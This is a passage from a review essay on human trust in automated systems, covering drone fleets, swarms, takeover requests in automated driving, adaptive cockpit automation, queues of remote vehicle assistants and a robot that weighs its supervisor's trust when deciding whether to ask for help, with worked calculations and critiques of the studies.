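A supervisor can tell from a drone's record how many of its reports to doubt, but not which ones. A display can help the supervisor decide which to doubt if it shows information that differs between right and wrong reports. Suppose a warning symbol appears beside 10% of right reports and 70% of wrong ones. The table gives the results for 100 reports from a 70% reliable drone and 100 from a 90% reliable one.

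| | 70% reliable drone | 90% reliable drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right reports with a warning | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong reports with a warning | 21 | 7 |
| Chance that a report with a warning is right | 25% | 56% |
| Correct decisions if the supervisor accepts everything | 70 | 90 |
| Correct decisions if the supervisor rejects reports with warnings | 84 | 88 |

The same warning leads to 14 more correct decisions for the worse drone but two fewer for the better one. A supervisor who ignores the better drone's warnings may therefore be behaving sensibly, even though they reject fewer wrong reports. Rejecting the better drone's doubtful reports avoids seven wasted trips but loses nine real finds, so it is still worthwhile if a wasted trip is more than about 1.3 times (9/7) as bad as a lost find.

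Hussein and colleagues think transparency matters most when a swarm is highly reliable. Their argument makes sense for the errors that remain. People who work with a reliable machine check less for themselves, and they can't tell from its good record which recommendation is wrong. They will probably miss the error unless a display points it out.

However, the Western Australian results suggest that people may not use the display when they most need it. Seeing the calculations did not help people reject more of the reliable aid's errors, perhaps because they had stopped examining them, though the experiment did not track where they looked. A display for a highly reliable drone should therefore draw attention to doubtful reports, as Okamura and Yamada's prompts did for doubtful choices. The symbol also has to be more accurate than the one in the table. If it appeared beside only 2% of the better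 drone's right reports, nine reports in 100 would carry a warning, and seven of those nine reports would be wrong.

Reliable behaviour is the better basis for deciding whether to use a machine at all, if operators see enough outcomes in conditions like those ahead. This may take longer than the US Army aviators' five-minute trials allowed. For judging individual recommendations, a more informative display is better if operators can check the recommendations against something else, such as a map or a commander's orders. Otherwise, the extra detail may only make operators more likely to agree.

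An experiment could separate these explanations by combining two levels of reliability, 70% and 90%, with three displays. The first would show only the recommendation, the second would add detail that exposes some of the errors, and the third would add the same amount of detail but in a form that exposes no errors. Participants would estimate the chance that each recommendation was right, then accept or reject it before learning the outcome. An eye tracker would record what they read.

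If people learn only from behaviour, their estimates should follow the machine's record and be the same with all three displays. If detail only makes people more trusting, both detailed displays should raise estimates for right and wrong advice alike. If detail helps people judge the advice, only the display that exposes errors should lower estimates for wrong advice. The eye tracker would show whether people with the 90% reliable machine missed errors because they didn't look or because they looked but didn't understand.

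The experiment would have to be large, because reliable machines produce few errors to study. At 90% reliability, only ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, so if someone truly rejects 65% of wrong recommendations, their measured rejection rate would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. If people's true rates also vary by about 20 points, each group would need roughly 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two displays, about twice the 48 or 49 per group in *Transparent Automated Advice*.

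## Does one faulty vehicle lower trust in the others?

Experiments on reliability and displays mostly measure trust in a single aid, but a supervisor of four survey drones has to decide how much to trust each one. If one drone keeps reporting boulders as cars, the supervisor may doubt only that drone, or all four.

A supervisor with system-wide trust expects the fleet's average of 86% from every drone, which is nine points too low for the three good ones. A supervisor with component-specific trust expects 95% from the good drones and 60% from the faulty one. The pull-down effect is how much a faulty machine lowers trust in a sound one, which is nine points in this example.

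Many people probably fall somewhere in between, which a simple formula can express:

trust in a drone = (1 − w) × the drone's own record + w × the fleet's average

Trust is component-specific if w is 0 and system-wide if w is 1. If w is 0.5, the supervisor trusts the good drones at about 91% and the fourth at about 73%. This supervisor knows which drone is worst but still undertrusts the others by four points. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, would call this system-wide trust, because they use the term whenever one component affects trust in another. An experiment can therefore provide evidence of system-wide trust even if its participants could tell the good machines from the bad one.

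The formula also implies that the pull-down shrinks as the fleet grows. Suppose one aid is right 70% of the time and the rest are always right. Full averaging then lowers trust in the sound aids by 15 percentage points in a fleet of two, 7.5 in a fleet of four, and 3.75 in a fleet of eight.

### From gauges to drones

In the simulated dairy, trust was mostly specific to each component. According to Lopez and colleagues, Lee and Moray's participants could lose trust in one subsystem without losing it in the others. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

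Later experiments found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each aid separately.

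People who have to steer and watch two gauges may be too busy to judge each aid separately. Rice and Geels therefore used more aids and dropped the second task. They also tested whether people's trust would become more specific to each aid if they knew how accurate the aids were and received feedback on their own performance (Shaw, 2022, *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*). Trust remained mostly system-wide. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reported a similar result with four gauges and aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved performance, but how often people agreed with the aids still showed largely system-wide trust.

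*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) found that errors by one aid among eight lowered trust in the other seven, which were perfect, and that false alarms did so more than misses.

The closest match to the four survey drones is an experiment in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), which Shaw describes more fully elsewhere. Each of 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets on their own and labelled the vehicles they found as enemy or friendly. The student could accept a label immediately or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, and for the others one drone was right only 70% of the time. In both groups, some students knew every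 drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after each response.

Without this information, students who had a faulty drone trusted all four about equally and checked their labels about equally often. With it, they rated the faulty drone lower than the others. But Walliser and colleagues found that informed students who had a faulty drone also rated the three perfect ones as less trustworthy. These students checked more labels, spent longer on the photographs and made more mistakes. They had been told that three of the drones were always right, so ignorance can't explain their lower trust in those drones.

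Shaw charts the ratings without stating the averages, but we can use the study's design to calculate how far trust would fall under different assumptions. If the drones report equally often, the fleet is right 92.5% of the time, so trust in the perfect drones would fall by 7.5 points if people judged every drone by the fleet's average. If people also gave each failure twice the weight of a success, trust would fall by 14 points, to 86% (92.5/(92.5 + 15)). That weighting is near the top of the range implied by Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment.

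A faulty vehicle can also lower trust in the others when people have several tasks to do. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. They trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether experienced operators would show the same effect, in a study described in Dolan (2024), *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots each commanded four uncrewed combat aircraft through six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft made an error.

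In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty aircraft lagged behind in the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one aircraft to strike a ground target, then answered questions about trust and mental workload.

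Each pilot therefore made 24 observations: four of faulty aircraft, 12 of sound aircraft flying alongside a faulty one, and eight of aircraft in scenarios without errors. If a faulty aircraft lowered trust in the others, pilots would trust the 12 less than the eight, but the study found no significant drop. Pilots reported a higher workload for faulty aircraft than for sound ones, and a lower workload for aircraft they trusted more. Lyons said there was no evidence that bad experiences with one machine had worsened the pilots' views of similar ones, but called for other studies to repeat the test.

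### Why the pilots might differ

The pilots may have done better because they were experts. Someone who has flown in formation for years knows that one late wingman is little reason to doubt the other three. But no students flew the same scenarios, so the study can't show whether expertise or some other difference explains the result. Lopez and colleagues also list an experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, with military cadets, among those that found a pull-down with drones. Cadets have far less experience than fighter pilots, but a military background alone doesn't seem to prevent a pull-down.

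Time spent with the system could matter more than general expertise. Lopez and colleagues point out that only three studies in this field ran over several days, and that these three are among the few to find component-specific trust. Two of them are Lee and Moray's dairy experiments. This explanation fits the pilots less well, because they had only six scenarios to get to know the aircraft.

Realism is harder to assess because the simulator study also involved a different kind of error. A lag in formation is mild and easy to attribute to one aircraft, and it ended once the aircraft caught up. If the aircraft had attacked the wrong target, a pilot might reasonably have wanted all four grounded until someone found out why. The pilots always learned which aircraft had gone wrong, because the air battle manager told them if they missed it, but the informed students in the experiment by Walliser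 and colleagues also knew which of their drones had gone wrong.

One possible explanation is that people mix up machines that look alike. Lyons and colleagues tried to make the aircraft easier to distinguish by calling some SNAKE and others LION and suggesting that the two types had different capabilities. Mixing the types made no difference to the pilots' trust. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given the pilots enough reason to care about the types. Kluck and colleagues, whose work Lopez and colleagues review, gave half of their participants four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Participants trusted the drones as a single system whether or not they looked different. They may have noticed the differences and still thought of each machine as just another drone.

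People can form different opinions of two drones. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, had 15 pairs of people search for threats with a red drone that was 90% accurate and a blue one that was 60% accurate. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone and rated their trust in it, then heard how much their partner trusted the other drone and rated that one too. The researchers modelled these ratings with a separate tally of good and bad experiences for each drone, which a partner's reports can also change. If one person trusts a drone at 0.8, their partner reports trusting it at 0.5, and they trust the partner at 0.9, their tally of bad experiences with that drone grows by 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.27, multiplied by a number for how much bad reports sway them.

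The model's typical error was 0.057 for the red drone and 0.082 for the blue one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fitted this well even though it includes no way for one drone's failures to affect trust in the other. This is only weak evidence that a faulty drone doesn't lower trust in the other. The model has six adjustable numbers for each person and drone, which could let it fit the data despite a modest effect, and no pair worked with two good drones for comparison.

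The most serious problem is that the study had only 13 pilots. In a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty aircraft in the group, a sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations of the pilots' individual changes. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not. Repeated ratings from each pilot reduce the noise, but they can't substitute for more pilots. The study is therefore better evidence against full averaging, under which the pilots would have rated faulty and sound aircraft alike, than against a faulty aircraft lowering ratings of the others by a few points.

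### Swarms

In a swarm, the operator may be unable to tell the robots apart, and so can hardly trust each one separately. Researchers instead study how trust in the whole swarm changes when some robots fail.

Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, describe an earlier experiment in which people watched recordings of a swarm searching for targets. The fewer robots had failed, the more willing people were to rely on the swarm in future. These people only watched and had nothing to lose if the swarm did badly, so Hamdan and colleagues let 23 people take part in the search and paid them 10 cents for every target. Each person completed six three-minute trials with 256 simulated robots. After one minute, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded, and the person could then change the swarm's heading once.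 The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and how long people waited before intervening.

| Robots degraded | Trustworthiness | Intention to rely on the swarm | Seconds before intervening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 |

All three measures were lower at 50% than at 5%, but none of the effects was statistically significant. Hamdan and colleagues say their study was underpowered because the COVID-19 pandemic cut it short. They calculate that it could reliably detect an effect only if degradation explained at least 5% of the variation. Degradation explained only 3% to 4%, so the result is not evidence that people ignore failed robots.

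Waiting time was a poor measure of trust. It barely correlated with the ratings, and operators may wait because a swarm often does better when left alone for a while.

A later online experiment did find an effect (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*). People were less willing to rely on a more degraded swarm, even after the analysis allowed for how many targets it had found. They also thought it was worse at holding together, avoiding obstacles and exploring efficiently. Capiola and colleagues interpret the results as support for system-wide trust.

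This is a looser use of the term than in the drone experiments. If 64 of 256 robots fail, trust in the swarm ought to fall somewhat, because a quarter of it is gone. A pull-down would mean that people also underrate the 192 robots that still work, and asking about trust in the whole swarm can't show this. Adjusting for the number of targets found helps, but a swarm that has found as many targets as before may still have less spare capacity for the next search. Capiola and colleagues' practical advice applies either way. They want displays to show the swarm's performance and health, so that operators don't abandon a working swarm or rely on a failing one.

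### Separate voices for separate parts

Different voices might make people see machines as separate, even if different colours and shapes do not. Lopez and colleagues tested this with 82 students and a simulated smart home, in which four automated subsystems each adjusted the lights in one room. Half of the students used one voice assistant for the whole house, and half used four assistants with different names and voices. The students could set any of the lights by hand. All four subsystems worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room lights were right only 60% of the time.

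| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | All rooms reliable | Living room faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust in the rooms without faults fell by only three points, which was not statistically significant. With one voice, it changed a lot. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices made trust specific to each component, and they take the large change with one voice as a sign of system-wide trust.

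But trust in those rooms rose by 19 points, whereas a pull-down would have lowered it. The single-voice students may have thought the other rooms rather good compared with the living room. By the end they trusted the sound rooms 44 points more than the faulty one, close to the 40-point difference in reliability. For students with four voices, the difference in trust was only 18 points, so resolution was better with a single voice. Lopez and colleagues accept that the single-voice students may have calibrated their trust better, but think it more likely that the faulty room influenced their view of the others.

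The design makes it hard to choose between these readings. Every student had the reliable trials first, and no group had 60 reliable trials in a row, so longer experience with rooms that always worked could have caused some of the rise. But that would not explain the difference between one voice and four.

The number of voices also had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. Overall, once the living room automation became faulty, students used it less there and more in the other rooms. In the experiment by Walliser and colleagues, information about each drone likewise made ratings more specific without a matching improvement in performance. Giving each survey drone its own voice might therefore lead a supervisor to rate the drones more separately but still make much the same decisions.

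Lopez and colleagues suggest that freedom to choose could explain why one faulty aid didn't lower their students' trust in the others. The lighting task was easy and had no time limit, whereas many of the earlier experiments gave people a hard task, a second task or little time. Someone who can barely keep up may need to treat all the aids alike. This idea doesn't explain the results for the fighter pilots, who had an aircraft to fly and four others to watch.

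### What would settle the question

A fall in trust in the sound drones can be reasonable. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is an 80% chance that the fourth drone's errors come from its own camera, and a 20% chance that they come from a software update that all four received. If the update is to blame, every drone is now right only 60% of the time. Weighing both possibilities, the supervisor should expect the first drone to be right 88% of the time (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60), seven points less than before. That is close to the nine-point drop that full averaging would produce. Shaw makes the related point that component-specific trust may be more accurate only when the machines really do work differently.

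The two kinds of doubt should change differently over time. If the first drone's next five reports are all correct, the chance that it has the bad update drops from 20% to about 2%, and the supervisor should again expect it to be right more than 94% of the time. A supervisor who judges each drone by the fleet average would keep undertrusting the first drone for as long as the fourth kept failing.

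An experiment could therefore tell some participants that the fault is in one drone's camera and others that it might be in shared software, then measure their trust in the working drones after each report. A comparison group with four working drones would show how much of any change comes from the faulty one. Participants should accept or reject each drone's reports and also estimate its accuracy as a percentage, because both information and separate voices changed people's ratings more than their behaviour.

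Testing whether expertise protects against the pull-down would require pilots and students to do the same task with the same errors. If students showed the full nine-point fall, pilots showed none, and individual changes in trust had a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would need about 45 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times the number of pilots that Lyons and colleagues had. The errors should also vary in severity, from a brief lag in formation to an attack on the wrong target. Pilots who still trusted the other three aircraft after one attacked the wrong target would be much stronger evidence of component-specific trust than pilots who still trusted them after one lagged briefly.

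## How handing control between machines and people changes trust

A takeover request shows the driver that the car has reached a limit, which may lower the driver's trust even when the car has worked as designed. Control can also pass from a person to a machine, as when software takes a task from a busy pilot, or between people, as when one remote assistant passes a vehicle to another.

### The steps of a handover

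Suppose a driverless delivery van reaches roadworks where a worker is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. The van's software can't interpret the gestures, so it needs help from a remote assistant.

| Step | What happens | What the assistant has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a limit | The software registers that it can't interpret the gestures | That the van asks whenever it needs help |
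| Choose whom to ask | The request goes to an assistant who is free | That someone is dealing with the other requests |
| Alert that person | A tone sounds and an icon flashes | That the alert is genuine and leaves time to act |
| Convey the situation | The screen shows video, a map and the reason for stopping | That the video is live and leaves out nothing important |
| Pass authority | The assistant draws a path and the van follows it | That the van will keep to the path but still brake for a pedestrian |
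| Confirm who is in control | The screen shows "Assistant 2 has control" | That the message is true |

Assistants learn least from experience about the first step, when the van decides whether to ask for help. Someone who has answered 200 requests knows how often the vans ask unnecessarily, but not how often a van should have asked and drove on. In the terms used for alarms, the requests show whether compliance makes sense. To judge whether to trust a van that doesn't ask, assistants need other evidence, such as test results or accident reports.

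The last step, updating the on-screen label that shows who has control, is easy to neglect because it looks minor. The label should change only when the van confirms that it has received the assistant's command. If it changes when the assistant sends the command, a lost message leaves the assistant believing that they have control while the van waits for instructions.

A handover between two assistants needs the same steps. Suppose the first assistant tells the van to ignore a temporary stop sign and then goes off shift. The second assistant can see the sign on the video but not the earlier instruction, so they have to trust their colleague to mention the instruction. Each may also think the other is watching the van.

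### How long a driver needs

In a car, usually only one person can take over, and that person may have just a few seconds to do it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond and how much time cars give them. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. A hand on the wheel doesn't count, because drivers can grab the wheel by reflex before they understand what is happening.

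Takeover times vary widely. In one study in the review, they averaged 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers. In another, which covered 520 cases from the literature, the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, also found that results varied strongly. Most drivers are fairly quick, but a minority take much longer, so a warning long enough for the average driver will be too short for some.

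The time budget is how long the driver has between the request and the point that the automation can't handle. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left to steer or brake properly once the driver has started to take over. In the studies that recommended a time budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. Many experiments allow 7 seconds in total, during which a car at 130 kilometres an hour covers about 250 metres. A driver who responds after 2.7 seconds has 4.3 seconds left, but one who needs 8 seconds reaches the obstacle before doing anything deliberate.

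A longer time budget isn't always safer. If the alert comes very early, the driver may look up, see an empty road and take the request for a false alarm. One study in the review found 7 seconds too long at 80 kilometres an hour, but suitable between 100 and 130. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict each driver's takeover time, from signs such as where the driver is looking, and then add a buffer. This could help drivers who are slow to take over, but it might make the system harder to learn, since the same alert would sometimes leave 6 seconds and sometimes 12.

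According to lecture slides from L3Pilot (2020), a European project on automated driving, drivers took over at least 1.4 seconds later when the request was only visual, and about a second sooner when they were familiar with the takeover scenario.

The evidence is mixed on whether drivers who understand the situation better take over faster and more safely. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites work by Jia, Huang and Du in which better situation awareness did not always shorten takeovers, especially in complex situations, and did not necessarily make them smoother or safer. In a study by Agrawal and Peeta, situation awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on its quality, while stress made it worse. The paper concludes that mental load and spare capacity matter more. A display that explains the roadworks in detail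 may therefore do little for a driver too overloaded to use the explanation.

### Trust after takeovers and malfunctions

Kraus and colleagues measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. In their first study, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car overtook other traffic on a motorway. Everyone received a takeover request early on and another near the end. About half also experienced a malfunction in between, when the car gave a warning, slowed and stopped at the side of the road. The second study had 47 participants and no takeover requests. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

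| Event | Before | Just after | After more automated driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First takeover request | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first study | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction, second study, little advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, second study, full advance information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Second takeover request, no earlier malfunction | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 |
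| Second takeover request, earlier malfunction | 5.99 | 5.80 | 5.50 |

Trust fell after the first takeover request and after malfunctions, then recovered as the car drove without errors. By the end of the automated overtaking, people who had experienced a malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not. But trust did not recover after the second takeover request. This may be because the drive ended soon afterwards, or because repeated requests do more lasting damage than a single one.

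In the second study, people given full advance information did not lose significant trust after the malfunction. They had learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. They had also practised with a malfunction and seen the car stop safely. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode. The full information did not significantly lower trust before the drive, so warning people about a weakness need not put them off.

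The explanation may have mattered more than the practice. Participants in the first study also experienced a malfunction during practice, but they weren't told the reason for it, and their trust still dipped. This is only weak evidence because it compares two separate experiments. The evidence from the second study is also thin, because the two groups that experienced a malfunction had 11 and 12 people, and Kraus and colleagues tested for a dip in each group separately. Finding a significant dip in one small group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ.

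In a later study, Ebinger and colleagues staged more alarming faults. On a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, near the start for half of the forty drivers and near the end for the other half. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. Among drivers with early failures, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second failure ended, and it then recovered fully. They watched the road more during the failures but soon went back to their videos.

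Whether this recovery is good calibration depends on what caused the fault. If a patch of worn lane markings had made the car swerve, drivers could reasonably trust it again on the next stretch. But these drivers had no explanation, and the car had left its lane twice within a few kilometres, so ten minutes of good driving was weak evidence that it would not do so again. The studies by Kraus and colleagues also show how trust changed but not how much trust the car deserved.

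### Trust and the quality of a takeover

A driver who trusts the car may respond more slowly to a request to take over, perhaps because they have been watching the road less. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier studies in which drivers with higher trust took longer to take over and were more likely to do nothing during takeover events. In its own experiment, a hidden person stood in for the automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The paper interprets this as a sign of trust, but the experiment had no trust questionnaire. Participants might also have done nothing because the car was already avoiding the hazard or because they had no time to act.

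Takeover time can change without a significant change in trust ratings. In the driving experiment with a talking robot, Taylor and colleagues found that the robot's reliability had a decisive effect on takeover time but no significant effect on trust ratings. Reliability did affect how often some drivers complied with requests, which they treat as a behavioural sign of trust.

A quick takeover can still be dangerous, since a driver who brakes hard after one second may cause the car behind to crash into them. Liang and colleagues point out that abrupt braking, which drivers find unpleasant, can score well on a common safety measure, the shortest time to a collision. *Highly automated driving* examined collisions during takeovers and found that working memory was the most important of the abilities tested, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Drivers with better inhibitory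 control, the ability to hold back a response, had a higher risk of collision. These results suggest that two drivers with equal trust could take over very differently.

A link between trust and slower takeovers would matter most when time is short. If a trusting driver needs 4 seconds to take control and a wary one needs 2, both have time to spare when the car alerts them 10 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. With a 5-second warning, the trusting driver has one second left to avoid it. Lowering that driver's trust might help, but so would an earlier alert.

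### Letting pilots choose

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested handovers in a simulated cockpit at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, managed four tasks at once: tracking a target, answering radio calls, switching off warning lights and balancing fuel between tanks. Automation could do any of these tasks, scoring about 80% to 85%.

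The software estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. It selected a task to automate when the estimate rose too high, and one to return to the aviator when the estimate fell too low. In forced handoffs, the software made the change itself. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. The opaque display showed only the switches, while the transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations of handoff and display.

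Voluntary handoffs improved the trust measures taken together (p = .002, partial eta squared = .34, a large effect), but transparency did not reliably improve them (p = .098). The table averages the results over both displays.

| Measure | Forced | Voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze on the fuel task while it was automated | 26% | 13% |
| Trust questionnaire: how well the system performs (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.19 |
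| Trust questionnaire: how well I understand it (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 5.08 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Most of the effect on trust comes from where the aviators looked. Neither questionnaire score differed significantly, and the only individual measure that did was gaze on the fuel task. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as distrust. But when tasks change hands without warning, aviators may also look at the fuel gauges to find out who is running the fuel task. The comprehension scores fit this explanation, because one question asked which tasks the software had recently automated, and people remember a change better if they made it themselves. Voluntary handoffs may therefore help partly by confirming who is in control. However, aviators scored lower on questions about what was currently on the screen when handoffs were voluntary (0.56 against 0.64).

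Vogl and colleagues also conclude that transparent displays raised workload (p = .002), and recommend opaque displays as the default. This conclusion is doubtful, because the aviators rated their workload almost the same with both displays, at about 61 out of 100. The effect came mainly from performance scores for multitasking and the warning lights, but the published averages for both are better with the transparent display (0.80 against 0.63 for multitasking). Either those averages have the wrong sign or the conclusion is backwards. The transparent panel also let aviators adjust how the automation made its decisions, so it may have added work as well as information.

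The study offers limited evidence about takeover requests because its software took work away when the aviator was busy and returned it when the aviator had time to spare. A car that reaches its limit hands over control whether or not the driver has time. The aviators could also decline a suggestion and carry on, but a driver who declines a takeover request needs a car that can stop safely by itself.

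Assisting a fleet remotely is even less like working in this cockpit. The aviators had all four tasks on one screen and had been doing them moments earlier, but a remote assistant may never have seen the vehicle that needs help. The assistant therefore has more to learn before agreeing to anything, and other vehicles wait in the meantime.

### Sixty vehicles and three assistants

Suppose a fleet has 60 delivery vans, each of which requests help once an hour on average. Each request takes an assistant two minutes, and three assistants are on duty. Requests arrive at an average of one per minute, so on average two assistants are busy and one is free. The assistants are therefore busy about 67% of the time.

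But requests don't arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random, and handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short requests and a few long ones), a standard formula from queueing theory gives the chance that all three assistants are busy when a request arrives. Let a be the average amount of work in progress, here 2, and let c be the number of assistants, here 3. First calculate:

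B = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a) = (8/6) × 3 = 4

Then:

chance of waiting = B / (1 + a + a²/2 + B) = 4 / (1 + 2 + 2 + 4) = 4/9

So about 44% of requests have to wait, for two minutes on average. The mean wait over all requests is 4/9 of that, or about 53 seconds. The table shows how sensitive these figures are to small changes.

| Situation | Requests that wait | Mean wait over all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
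| As described | 44% | 53 seconds |
| Each request takes 10 seconds longer | 53% | 82 seconds |
| 75 requests an hour instead of 60 | 70% | 2 minutes 49 seconds |
| A fourth assistant | 17% | 10 seconds |

Ten extra seconds to understand the scene or confirm consent would raise the mean wait by more than half. That may be justified if it prevents a bad decision, but the other vans would wait longer.

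Some waits are much longer than the average. With three assistants and 60 requests an hour, about 27% of requests wait more than a minute, and about two an hour wait more than five minutes. A van therefore has to reach a safe state on its own, for example by pulling over, rather than keep moving towards a hazard and rely on someone answering. The assistant can then help it get going again. Stopping in the lane might not be enough, because a van that waits five minutes in a junction could block an ambulance.

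Requests may also come in clusters, which the formula ignores. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and 12 vans ask three operators for help at once, the last three vans wait six minutes, even if each request takes exactly two minutes and no other van needs help.

The queue also affects what assistants can learn about the vans. Each assistant answers about 20 requests an hour, but sees any given van only about once every three hours. They would struggle to form separate opinions of 60 vans, so they will probably judge the fleet as a whole. They also see the vans mainly when something has gone wrong. If a van handles 500 situations an hour and requests help with one, an assistant who judges it by the requests alone will think it much less capable than it is.

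### Robots that choose when to ask

Requests for help take up people's time, so a robot might ask only when the help is likely to be worth it. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes a robot that also takes the supervisor's trust into account. The simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a student watched on video. It could try to pick up an object or ask the student to do it with a joystick. The student could also interrupt and take over without being asked.

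The robot succeeded 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% of the time when obstacles were in the way. The team gained 3 points if the robot succeeded, lost 4 if it failed, gained 1 if the student helped on request and got 0 if the student interrupted.

Data from 33 students provided a model in which trust is either high or low, and the robot estimates the probability that it is high from what has happened so far. With difficult objects, students let the robot carry on 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. An uninterrupted attempt at a difficult object is worth 1.25 points on average (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4). Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth about 1.18 points if trust is high and 0.54 if it is low, while asking for help is always worth 1. If b is the probability that trust is high, the two options are equal when:

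1.25 × (0.94b + 0.43(1 − b)) = 1

This gives a threshold b of about 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues found the same threshold with a fuller calculation that included effects on later trials. Their robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with difficult ones unless the probability of high trust is above 0.73.

Suppose the probability that a supervisor's trust is high starts at 0.82, the model's estimate for a new supervisor, and the robot drops a difficult object. The estimate falls to 0.57, so the robot asks for help with the next difficult object. According to the model, each request has a 13% chance of turning low trust into high trust, perhaps because the robot seems cautious. After four requests, the estimate is back above 0.73, and the robot tries a difficult object by itself again.

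The 13% has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so requests may have no effect on trust. In that case, the estimate would stay at 0.57 and the robot would keep asking for help with every difficult object. It would never attempt one itself, even though success with a difficult object restores trust best in the model, with a 64% chance of turning low trust into high. Dairy operators who switched to manual control had a similar problem, because they stopped seeing how well the automation worked.

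Mangalindan and colleagues then tested the trust-aware robot with 18 new students, who each also worked with a robot that ignored trust. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Students also rated their trust higher after working with the trust-aware robot (50.7 against 44.9).

However, the experiment compared a robot that sometimes asked for help with one that never did. The robot that ignored trust never asked because its designers had calculated that attempting a difficult object was worth 1.02 points on average, barely more than the 1 point for asking. A robot that asked equally often, but at random, would show how much of the benefit came from estimating trust. Fewer failed attempts could also explain the higher trust ratings, even if the students did not care whether the robot asked.

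The rule could also make overtrust more dangerous. The robot is equally likely to fail with a difficult object however much the student trusts it, but it stops asking for help when trust is high, when the student is also least likely to interrupt. In a game, the penalty is 4 points. A delivery van could hurt someone, so it should decide when to ask for help based on its chance of causing harm. Trust might reasonably affect only how much it explains.

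Each student also had only one robot and could answer it immediately. If 60 vans followed the same rule, a failure reported across the fleet could lower every assistant's trust and make many vans send requests more often. If that raised the total from 60 to 75 requests an hour, the mean wait would more than triple, and assistants would have less time to see whether the vans had improved.

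## Whether laboratory findings hold for operators at work

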